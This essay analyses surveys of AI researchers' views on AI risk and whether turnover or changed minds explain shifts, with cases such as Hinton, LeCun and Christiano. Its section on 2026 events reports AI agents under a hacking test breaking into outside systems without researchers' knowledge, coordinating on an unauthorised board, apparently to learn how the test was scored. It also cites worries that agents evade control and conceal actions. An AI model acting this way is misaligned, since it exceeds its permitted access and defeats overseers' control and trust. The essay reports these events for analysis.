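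The sampling also misses people who have stopped publishing. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the companies building the most advanced models are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. The earlier breakdown of a field's mean counts these people as leavers, although they still work in machine learning and some are at the centre of it. Losing them lowers the mean risk estimate if they were more worried than everyone else and raises it if they were less worried. Portfolio reports that the leaders of these companies expect far more progress than the median expert on a separate forecasting panel, so a sample with more of their staff might give an earlier HLMI date than 2042.

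The 2024 sample is a smaller complication. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, then removed almost a quarter of them because it had invited those people by mistake, which left 1,580. The 2024 results are directly comparable with those from 2023 only if both surveys applied the same filter.

### A probability or a worry?

Critics of ESPAI have mostly objected to its framing. In January 2024, news stories reported that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, shortening a question that also covered permanent disempowerment. Scientific American then published *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was among those who objected to how AI Impacts framed its questions. Asking for the probability of human extinction invites people to consider something they may never think about. A researcher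 who finds the idea far-fetched may answer 1 or 5 per cent as a polite way of saying "unlikely", because zero looks dogmatic to a scientist.

Researchers at University College London, who have criticised ESPAI's framing, asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to name their main concern about AI, without giving them a list. Only about 3 per cent named existential risk.

The two surveys don't directly contradict each other, since one measures how likely people think an outcome is and the other measures what comes to mind when they think about AI's dangers. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still name disinformation, because she sees disinformation every day. ESPAI respondents also put disinformation ahead when asked about concern instead of probability. In 2024 AI Impacts asked how much concern various developments over the next thirty years deserve, and 83 per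 cent of respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread, for instance through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

It is still odd for a person to believe in a one-in-ten chance of human extinction and have some other main concern. One explanation is that many ESPAI respondents who answered 5 or 10 per cent held that estimate loosely and wouldn't defend it or act on it. Another is that people understand "concern" to mean problems that already exist or that they could do something about. Both are plausible, and if the first is right, the move from 5 to 10 per cent is weak evidence of a change in belief. But the 3 per cent figure doesn't show how many researchers take the risk seriously, because a risk that everyone ranked second would score zero on an open question with one main answer.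 A large share of researchers, 46 per cent, expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI with badly set goals.

Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust ESPAI's methods are, though she accepts that a terse write-up of the 2022 round may have been partly to blame. In that round, AI Impacts showed each extinction question to only part of the sample. Of the 738 respondents, 149 answered the main wording and 162 answered the one about loss of control, which online critics mistakenly took to mean that four-fifths had declined to answer. The small numbers do make the results less precise, since a median from 149 people could easily have come out differently.

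The framing objection applies much more to the level of the answers than to changes in them. If the main wording raises everyone's estimate by 5 points, it should do so in every round and leave the difference between rounds unchanged. But this holds only if people keep reacting to the wording in the same way. After 2022 many researchers met the subject in the news and in arguments among colleagues, so a question that had once seemed eccentric may have come to seem normal. A respondent who would earlier have typed zero out of embarrassment could now type 5 without having changed her mind.

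Researchers who give a high estimate of catastrophe can still be optimistic overall. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought that good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of those who thought that bad outcomes were more likely, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones. Many ESPAI respondents are thus uncertain in both directions, which may explain why researchers disagree on policy. In 2024, 34 per cent said that they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, 29 per cent preferred the current speed, and 34 per cent preferred something slower. The share favouring a much slower pace had grown from 5 to 9 per cent, a change that the median response would not show.

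### After December 2024

The most recent ESPAI answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations. One poll of researchers was taken after those incidents, but it is far smaller than ESPAI. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Almost four in ten wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Thirty per cent found it very plausible that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half (48.5 per cent) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

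Those answers look similar to those from 2024, when 34 per cent preferred a slower pace, but the poll is a poor test of whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. Its questions differ from ESPAI's, and it accepted people whose papers had appeared only as preprints. With 103 respondents, sampling error alone is about 9 percentage points in either direction, so the share of researchers who want to slow down could have fallen slightly since 2024 or risen by more than a third.

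## Did new researchers or changed minds produce the shift?

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date by which ESPAI respondents gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance became 13 years earlier. Too few people joined the field in those fourteen months to have caused this alone, so many researchers must have changed their minds. Newcomers probably also explain little of the rise in estimates of AI risk between 2023 and 2024, though that rise is small enough that something else, such as a change in who replied, could have caused it. Newcomers could, however, have produced all of the growth in support for safety research since 2016.

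These conclusions are indirect. The published analysis of the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI rounds doesn't attempt to fully separate conversion from turnover, and neither does the only study that re-contacted ESPAI respondents.

### Do newcomers answer differently?

New researchers change a field's average view only if their views differ from those of the researchers who stay. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, looked for such differences in the 2023 survey round by calculating what share of each group gave at least a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effects of HLMI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The share among all respondents was 57.8 per cent.

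| Measure of seniority | Broadest group | Middle group | Most senior group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100 or more: 62.3% | 1,000 or more: 59.0% | 10,000 or more: 56.3% |
| Start of PhD | By 2018: 58.8% | By 2013: 58.5% | By 2003: 54.7% |
| Years in current field | 5 or more: 54.4% | 10 or more: 51.4% | 20 or more: 48.0% |

The groups in each row overlap, since anyone with 10,000 citations also has 100. The share falls from left to right in every row, so the most senior researchers were a little less worried. But nearly half of those with twenty years in their field still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, so the old guard does not seem to dismiss the idea. Researchers with at least 100 citations were more worried than respondents as a whole, which suggests that those with fewer were less worried. Grace and her colleagues concluded that seniority had little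 effect.

Answers differed more by years in the field than by PhD date. Those who began a PhD by 2013 answered almost exactly like everyone else, while those with ten years in their current field were about 6 points below the average. This recalls Kuhn's "so young or so new", because someone who finished a PhD in 2005 may have moved into a different area of AI in 2020. The evidence is limited, though, because the same paper's chart of timelines by years in the field covers only 208 of the 2,778 people who took the survey. If 50 people had twenty years or more, chance alone could move their 48 per cent by 14 points in either direction.

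Taken at face value, the figures imply that the share of researchers giving a chance of at least 5 per cent was roughly 7 points higher among newer researchers than among older ones. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, so about half had five years or more, and 54.4 per cent of that half gave a chance of at least 5 per cent. Since the overall share was 57.8 per cent, the share among the newer half must have been about 61 per cent.

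A 7-point gap in that share only slightly changes the mean, which was 9 per cent on this question. If the people who answered below 5 per cent averaged 1 per cent, the others averaged about 15 per cent, so moving 7 people in every 100 from the first group to the second would raise the mean by about 1 point. The mean was nearly twice as high for the main wording of the extinction question, so the equivalent gap there might be about 2 points.

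Neither years in the field nor citations had a statistically significant effect on timelines, but where respondents had studied mattered more. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and their median answer to the extinction questions was 10 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Turnover could therefore shift the field's averages by changing where its researchers had studied, even if new and established researchers from the same region agreed. The effect in a single year would be modest. If the share of respondents educated in Asia, which was about 39 per cent in 2023, had risen by 10 percentage points, the average predicted date would have been about a year earlier.

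Grace and her colleagues don't break down views on policy by seniority, so whether newer researchers are keener on safety research remains open.

Other surveys add little about career stage. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report the University College London survey in which about 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. They tested whether worries varied with gender, employer, optimism, opinion of the public's understanding, and belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, but not with career stage. Researchers who think AGI is inevitable were clearly more likely to name existential risk or the difficulty of aligning AI with human values (5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent of those who don't).

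*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* includes an analysis by age, but the researchers treated it as exploratory, and they asked whether AI systems could have experiences. Grace and colleagues report that in a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers by Michael and colleagues, 36 per cent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target population took part, and a single survey can't show whether opinion was changing.

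### The same researchers, asked twice

The most direct evidence on whether individual researchers changed their minds comes from Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to usable answers from both years. As far as the team knew, nobody had re-contacted a group of AI forecasters before.

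The combined 50 per cent date for HLMI among these 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076 in about three years. The change wasn't statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people. Zhang and her colleagues also surveyed a new sample of researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, whose date was 2060. They recalculated the 2016 respondents' date as 2058, so comparing the two cross-sections would suggest almost no change.

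One reading is that conversion and turnover pulled in opposite directions. If established researchers had moved to 2076 and the field as a whole was at 2060, newcomers must have expected HLMI much sooner. With half the field new, their date would have been around 2044. (This is only a rough guide, because the combined dates aren't simple averages.)

There are good reasons to doubt that reading. The panel answered ESPAI's usual HLMI question, which covers every task. The fresh sample was asked about an easier target, machines that can do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. An easier target should have an earlier date, so the wording probably explains part of the gap between 2060 and 2076. The panel also wasn't typical of the 2016 respondents. Fourteen per cent of those who replied in 2019 had an undergraduate degree from Asia,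 compared with 29 per cent of those who didn't reply, and researchers who had studied in Asia gave much earlier dates in both years.

The panel is also too early to settle this question, because its members gave their second answers before ChatGPT, before timelines shortened sharply, and before the median estimate of AI risk rose. It does show that established researchers could change their forecasts substantially while the field's average barely moved, and not necessarily in the direction the field later took.

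A later panel would be more useful, and AI Impacts may already have some of the data for one. Grace and colleagues mention that many researchers had taken a round of the survey before 2023. If 60 per cent of the 738 respondents from 2022 published at one of the six venues in the following year, about 443 people would have received another invitation. If 24 per cent of those replied, as in Zhang's panel, about 106 would have answered both times. That group would be small, but it would be twice the size of Zhang's and would span the fourteen months in which opinion moved most.

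The Forecasting Research Institute puts specific questions about AI to experts, experienced forecasters and the public, then measures their accuracy over time. In late spring 2026 it asked for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. If the same members answer such a question again, the change in their answers will measure conversion, but not the effect of newcomers. Unlike ESPAI's measure of AI risk, the question includes disasters that most people survive and leaves out a permanent loss of control that kills nobody.

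### How many researchers are new?

The sizes of the surveys' mailing lists roughly show how fast the field has grown. Zhang and her colleagues contacted 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018. For the other years, the size of the list can be estimated from the number of replies and the response rate. In 2022, for example, 738 replies at a rate of 17 per cent imply about 4,350 invitations. AI Impacts invited only a random half of the authors because it split its addresses equally with another survey, so the full list had about 8,700 people.

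| Year of publication | Authors on the list, NeurIPS and ICML only | Minimum share new since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 1,700 | – |
| 2018 | 2,652 | 36% |
| 2021 | about 8,700 | 70% |
| 2022 | about 10,700 | 19% |

The last column follows from the sizes alone. Even if all 2,652 authors from 2018 had published again in 2021, they would have filled less than a third of the later list. The true share of new names must be higher, since many authors don't publish at the same conferences every time. (The 2022 figure assumes that 58 per cent of the 18,459 working addresses belonged to NeurIPS or ICML authors, the same proportion as among those who opened the survey.)

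The lists contain only people whose addresses the researchers could find, and coverage may have improved between 2018 and 2021. If the 2018 list missed half of that year's authors, the minimum share of new names in 2021 drops from 70 to 39 per cent.

The second, more awkward weakness is that a new name on the list isn't necessarily new to AI. O'Donovan and her colleagues found that 165,226 people had written AI papers posted on a preprint server in just over four years, whereas about 21,800 people published at ESPAI's six venues in 2022. Many people who appear at those venues for the first time have therefore probably worked in AI for years and published elsewhere, and their views may have been much like those of the people already on the list.

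Length of service gets around this. If the median respondent has five years' experience, and the number of people from each starting year shrinks smoothly with seniority, the share with less than t years is

1 − 2^(−t/5)

For fourteen months (t = 1.17), the share is 15 per cent. The 2023 question was about the area of AI in which people had worked longest. Their total time in AI may have been longer, so the share of real newcomers may be lower than 15 per cent.

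Fourteen months is the right interval for both recent comparisons, since AI Impacts ran its last three rounds in summer 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The mailing lists can't be used to check the 15 per cent figure for the second interval. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), compared with 20,066 the year before, so the list had stopped growing. But a list can stay the same size with any amount of turnover, from none to complete replacement.

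### How extreme would the newcomers have to be?

Suppose that nobody who stayed in the field changed their answer, and that the people who left were typical of it. The newcomers' average must then be

old average + (change in average ÷ newcomers' share)

The mean estimate of AI risk rose from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent between 2023 and 2024. If newcomers made up a quarter of respondents and everyone else's mean stayed the same, the newcomers' mean would have to be 16.2 + 2.1/0.25 = 24.6 per cent to produce this rise. If they made up 15 per cent, it would have to be 30.2 per cent. The table applies the same calculation to other changes, and includes a share of 50 per cent to allow for people who were new to the conferences but not to AI.

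| Change | Old → new average | Newcomers' average if 15% are new | If 25% are new | If 50% are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AI risk, main wording, 2023–24 | 16.2% → 18.3% | 30.2% | 24.6% | 20.4% |
| Share putting AI risk at 10% or more, 2023–24 | 46.5% → 51% | 76.5% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| Chance of HLMI by 2047, 2022–23 | about 40% → 50% | over 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, 2022–23 | 14% → 9% | below zero | below zero | 4% |

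The timelines row is calculated from probabilities instead of dates because ESPAI's 50 per cent date comes from averaged probability curves. In the 2023 round the curve reached 50 per cent in 2047. In the 2022 round it passed 10 per cent in 2029 and 50 per cent in 2060, and a straight line between those points gives 33 per cent for 2047. Curves of this kind usually climb faster at the beginning, so 40 per cent is a more generous guess, and it leaves a smaller shift that the arrival of new researchers would have to account for.

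Even so, newcomers who made up 15 per cent of the field couldn't have caused the shift alone. If everyone else still put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 40 per cent, the newcomers would have had to put it above 100 per cent. If a quarter of the field was new, they would have had to put it at 80 per cent. A gap that wide should show up when respondents are compared by time in the field, but Grace and her colleagues found no significant effect.

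The other obvious explanations don't account for the shift either. AI Impacts added four venues in 2023, but the HLMI date differed by only about a quarter of a year between authors at those venues and authors at the original two. The response rate fell only from 17 to 15 per cent. For the loss of people with later dates to move the average this far, those people would have had to give a probability below zero, which is impossible. The change was also too large to be chance. Among people whom AI Impacts asked for a year instead of a probability, the average 50 per cent date, after removing the most extreme answers, came forward by about 12.5 years, with a 95 per cent range of 7.6 to 17.4. The kind of person who replies could have changed in some other way, but the simplest explanation is that many researchers already in the field revised their forecasts.

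Surprisingly, the last row of the table moves the other way. In the same fourteen months, the mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share who put it at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The median did not change, but the fall is well outside what chance would produce with samples of this size. Even if every newcomer had put the risk at zero, newcomers would have had to make up 36 per cent of the field to lower the mean this much on their own.

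So researchers who were already in the field probably became less worried about the worst outcome as they came to expect HLMI sooner. They also gave less weight to extremely good outcomes, so perhaps they were moving away from extremes in general. A change in who replied is a more serious possibility here than for timelines. Grace and her colleagues describe authors at the old and new venues as having very similar opinions, but they compare the two groups in detail only on timelines. In any case, people who change their minds don't necessarily become more concerned. Mean estimates rose in the next round, though the question was different, and some of the same people may have moved in both directions.

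It is harder to tell whether new researchers or changed minds produced the 2023–24 rise in estimates of AI risk. The second row of the table pools the three wordings of the extinction question. Grace and her colleagues found that 47, 51 and 41 per cent of respondents to these wordings put the risk at 10 per cent or more in 2023, an average of 46.5 per cent when weighted by the number of respondents. If 15 per cent of the field was new and newcomers alone produced the rise, about three-quarters of them must have put the risk at 10 per cent or more, some 30 points above the others. The gap between newer and older researchers in 2023 was about 7 points, on a similar question.

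Newcomers probably contributed a small part of the rise in the mean. If they were 2 points more worried than everyone else and made up 15 per cent of the field, they added 0.3 points, or about a seventh of the 2.1-point rise. The other 1.8 points would come from researchers changing their minds or from a change in who replied, and a falling response rate could account for all 1.8.

This could underestimate the newcomers' effect, because the comparison by seniority covers people who had published by 2022 and so had mostly chosen AI before ChatGPT made it famous. Those who joined afterwards may have been drawn in by high salaries or by the same events that alarmed others. If so, the views of earlier newcomers are a poor guide to theirs. But with a 15 per cent share, they would have needed a mean estimate of 30 per cent, nearly twice the field's, to produce the rise on their own.

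Departures matter even less. If 3 per cent of the field left in fourteen months, all of them twenty-year veterans who were 10 percentage points less likely than the others to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, the share of researchers giving that answer would rise by 0.03 × 10, or 0.3 points. Moves to companies are more common than retirements, but academics and industry researchers in the 2023 sample had the same median answer to the extinction questions, 5 per cent. The sample leaves out company researchers who have stopped publishing, whose views could be quite different.

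### From fourteen months to six years

Newcomers have far more influence over a longer period. The lists of NeurIPS and ICML authors grew from about 1,700 to 8,700 between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, so at least 80 per cent of the people eligible in 2022 hadn't been eligible in 2016. Support for giving safety research more priority rose from 49 to 69 per cent over the same period. If none of the earlier authors had changed their minds, 74 per cent of newcomers (49 + 20/0.8) would have had to support it to produce that rise, which is plausible. Even if the 2016 list missed half the people publishing at those conferences, so that only about 60 per cent of the later pool was new, 82 per cent support among newcomers would have been enough.

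Turnover could have caused the increase, but it may not have. If it did, support for more safety research should be about 25 percentage points lower among researchers who joined before 2016 than among those who joined later, with no gap if both groups changed their views by the same amount. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, but only a fraction of respondents reported how long they had worked in their area, so the comparison would be rough.

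New researchers do not necessarily bring new opinions. At least four-fifths of the pool changed between 2016 and 2022, yet the 50 per cent date for HLMI moved by a year or two. It moved more in the following fourteen months, when most of the researchers had been in the field throughout. The median chance given to an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2022, but 2 per cent in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, so there was no steady rise for successive waves of newcomers to explain.

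## What has led individual AI researchers to change their minds?

Many machine learning researchers revised their forecasts after 2022, but the survey answers don't explain why. A few famous researchers have given their reasons in public. Three of them, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, for their work on neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio became publicly alarmed about AI in 2023, and LeCun did not. In May of that year, Hinton was 75, LeCun was 62 and Bengio was 59.

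### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton, who left Google in the spring of 2023, said that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). He told the *New York Times* that he had thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" (quoted in The Decoder).

According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the human brain. Language models such as GPT-4 undermined that belief. He estimated that they know a thousand times as much as a person, despite having far fewer connections than a brain, and that they were starting to reason with common sense. He was also struck by how easily they share knowledge. Copies of a model running on different machines can immediately share whatever one of them learns, while people have to teach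 each other slowly, in sentences.

Hinton gave the same reason two years later, in a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He said that ChatGPT changed the public's mind, but he changed his own when he realised that digital minds could do things biological ones can't. His two accounts agree, and he gave the first around the time he changed his mind, so they are better evidence than the memoir Planck wrote late in life.

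He also explained why he had dismissed the idea before. Other people had seen the danger twenty years earlier, but neural networks were then so poor at vision and language that worrying about their outsmarting anyone seemed silly. PPC Land quotes him as saying, after his change of mind, that "even I find it very hard to take it seriously".

Geoffrey Hinton's forecast changed, but the public also heard more of what he thought in 2023 because he was freer to speak. TIME reports that he left Google so that he could talk openly about the dangers of AI. In March 2023, before he left, he told CBS News that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*.

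Hinton's later estimates of the risk are a poor guide to whether he changed his mind again. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him giving a 10 per cent chance of extinction within twenty years, and also saying in April 2024 that the existential threat was "more than 50%". In the 2025 podcast he said 10 to 20 per cent. In September 2026 he told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was not unreasonable, according to *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026). If the risk is the same every year, 10 per cent in ten years is 19 per cent in twenty, so the latest figure is nearly double the first. But Hinton calls all such numbers gut feelings, and his reasons have hardly changed.

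Bengio also explains his change of mind in terms of timing. In a TED talk quoted by International Business Times, he said that "we thought AI would happen in decades or centuries", and that it might now take only a few years. It is unclear how much "we" refers to him and how much to the whole field. In 2023 he signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and he now chairs the International AI Safety Report. He worries most about agency, meaning AI that acts in the world instead of only answering questions.

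In these accounts, both men changed their minds about when superhuman machines would arrive, and the danger then seemed urgent. Neither describes having once thought such machines would be safe. The average ESPAI respondent also came to expect HLMI sooner in those months, but did not become more worried.

### Did age get in the way?

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about AI risk at 75, so age does not always prevent such a change. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the oldest, Hinton, and the youngest, Yoshua Bengio, changed their minds, while Yann LeCun, whose age falls between theirs, did not.

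Still, Hinton's case is a weak test of the age claim, because his new view did not require him to give up the ideas he had built his career on. He had argued for some fifty years, against most of the field, that networks modelled on the brain would work, and in 2023 he concluded that they worked better than he had expected. The Energeticists, by contrast, had to admit that they were wrong about heat. Hinton did have to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reports that he feels no guilt and would do the same research again, but wishes he had thought about safety earlier.

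His position may also have helped. He told Brown's audience that he was leaving Google partly because of his age, and a celebrated professor about to retire risks far less by criticising his industry than a 35-year-old researcher at the same company would. Job security may have similarly helped the older scientists who accepted plate tectonics early.

Hinton's account of how neural networks won acceptance is closer to Planck's principle, but only partly. Few good universities had groups working on them, he says, so the best students who believed in the approach came to him, and some went on to play leading roles at companies such as OpenAI. New researchers therefore helped change the field. But while Planck's principle concerns the deaths of opponents, Hinton thinks the deaths of two supporters slowed acceptance. John von Neumann and Alan Turing, two founders of computing, both believed in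 modelling machines on the brain, and both died young. He thinks the field would have accepted neural networks much sooner if either had lived.

### Researchers who did not move

LeCun, who was once a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton, had seen the same advances and drew a different conclusion. In the 2025 podcast, Hinton summarises LeCun's view as being that people will stay in control of AI systems because they build them and will make them obedient. Hinton is a friend paraphrasing a view he rejects, but his summary shows that they disagree about whether people will stay in control. Hinton also hopes that enough good research will find a way to build AI that never wants to harm people, but he is much less sure that it will succeed in time.

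LeCun worries more about who controls AI. The Washington state broadcaster TVW quotes him as saying that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will stand between people and nearly all their information. If a few companies or governments control it, they can shape what everyone knows. Warnings about runaway machines can add to this danger by encouraging rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow, an argument TVW attributes to sceptics in general.

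Klainerman (2026), a mathematician rather than an AI researcher, sets out the technical case for doubt at greater length in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, written after a run of striking AI results in mathematics. He accepts that existing systems can improve parts of themselves, such as the code that trains them, but denies that this comes close to a process that keeps improving itself without human help. He draws a comparison with chemists, who can make many components of a living cell but can't assemble them into one that sustains itself. He also argues that training works towards a goal that people have set, and asks what goal could have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity.

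The analogy with cells is suggestive but doesn't show that the problem in AI is equally hard. Software can test a change to itself in minutes, while chemists trying to make life have no such quick way to measure whether they are getting closer. But Klainerman is right that people who predict an intelligence explosion should explain how it would keep going.

Nobody knows yet who is right about AI risk, so it would be a mistake to treat LeCun as one of Planck's stubborn opponents. A researcher who has weighed the arguments and found them weak has no reason to change their mind. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, expects the basic disagreements to last until it is too late to act on the answer. If so, evidence may never settle this dispute as it settled the one over Boltzmann's atoms.

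### The events of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skill. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the break-in after exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that OpenAI's agents got into outside systems without its researchers knowing.

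Several AI researchers made alarming statements in the following weeks. The first to attract wide attention was Jacob Coxon, aged 27, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years training models there and at OpenAI. According to Klainerman, his posts received more than 170 million views within days. Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives sound measured in the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately".

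That claim is about old views that people had kept quiet, and it doesn't suggest that Coxon's colleagues had recently changed their minds. The replies fit this reading. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. The only change he mentioned was that AI was beginning to improve itself faster than the company had expected. Coxon entered the industry in about 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was already in the news, so he counts as a new entrant, whatever he believed when he arrived.

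Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", though this is one employee's impression. In the 2023 ESPAI round, the most senior respondents were slightly less worried than the rest. Both could be accurate, since Anthropic's early staff may have chosen the company because they were already worried. In that case, the pattern Marks describes would reflect who joined early rather than people changing their minds.

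Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of development, and international cooperation. He was already concerned about the risk. Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Amodei wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Paul Christiano in 2016. His public call to slow down was new in 2026, and people can change their minds about a remedy without changing their estimate of the danger.

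Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wrote in October that there was about a 50 per cent chance of everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI, and that it was time to pause. He had worked on the subject for almost a decade. A high estimate is evidence of a changed mind only if the same person gave a lower one before, and the opening of Irving's essay doesn't describe such a change.

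### What changed for Christiano

Christiano is the best-documented case of 2026 because he has published estimates at several dates. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, and he joined the board of its non-profit foundation in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he now believes there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which he put at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three.

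He gave two reasons. The first was that AI might soon do AI research by itself, and if each generation of systems speeds up work on the next, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. The second was that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead agents to evade human control and hide what they have done. He wrote that this had long seemed possible in theory, but recent incidents suggested it was more than theoretical. Few researchers have tied a change in their views to particular events so clearly.

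Yet Christiano already took the risk seriously. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, with no deadline, and warned that his numbers varied from day to day. That October, the notes to Patel's interview, *Paul Christiano*, gave his timeline for powerful AI as a 15 per cent chance by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. If a takeover was equally likely whenever powerful AI arrived, these figures imply a risk of about 3 per cent by 2030 (0.15 × 22). In September 2026 he gave 15 per cent for a period ending in 2029, about five times as much. The comparison is rough, since he may have been picturing different systems and outcomes, but he could have reached the new figure just by expecting powerful AI sooner.

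Two months later, in a second interview with Patel (2026), he said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This may not be a further change, because his September estimate of 4 per cent was already closer by ratio to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also said the risk would be significantly higher than 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed.

### A period effect?

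The breach and the statements that followed could have caused a period effect. If they did, researchers who joined the field in 2012 and those who joined in 2024 should both be more worried in a survey taken after July 2026 than in one taken before it. The latest ESPAI answers are older than the breach, so nobody can make that comparison yet. The cause would also be hard to identify. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, and a researcher alarmed that week might have been reacting to the resignation or to the announcement.

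A shared event also need not push everyone in the same direction. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who disclaim any expertise in AI see little evidence in the Hugging Face case that the agents acted of their own volition. They note that people who debunk such reports usually blame bad programming or careless security. The two writers still think that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. A researcher who already believed this could read the METR report closely without changing their mind. If worried researchers grew more worried and sceptics more sceptical, the average level of concern would hardly move.

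### An audience before and after

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is a small study of whether people changed their minds at a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

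About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer. The result depended on how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change |
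|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups began with similar estimates, so the more knowledgeable people still had room to change theirs. They had probably heard the arguments already and made up their minds. This fits Hinton's account, in which the idea had been around for years and new machines changed his mind. The fall among the experts comes from two people and could easily be chance.

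The study has serious limits as evidence about researchers. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, in any subject. The audience had chosen to come, and those who disliked the argument may have left before the second survey. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. When asked the same question again an hour later, some people may have given the answer they thought was expected, though anonymity would have reduced that pressure. They chose among seven bands, so moving one band in the middle of the scale counted as a change of about 20 points. They rated their earlier familiarity only afterwards, when having just learned a lot might have made them feel they had known little. Nobody surveyed them again a month later, so the study can't distinguish lasting changes from the temporary ones that Kiley and Vaisey often found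 in panel data.

### Why famous cases can't give a rate

The rate at which researchers change their minds is the number who did so divided by the number who could have. Famous cases include only some of those who did, and they don't tell us how many could have. Two of the three 2018 Turing Award winners became alarmed, but even if the three were a random sample of researchers, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent.

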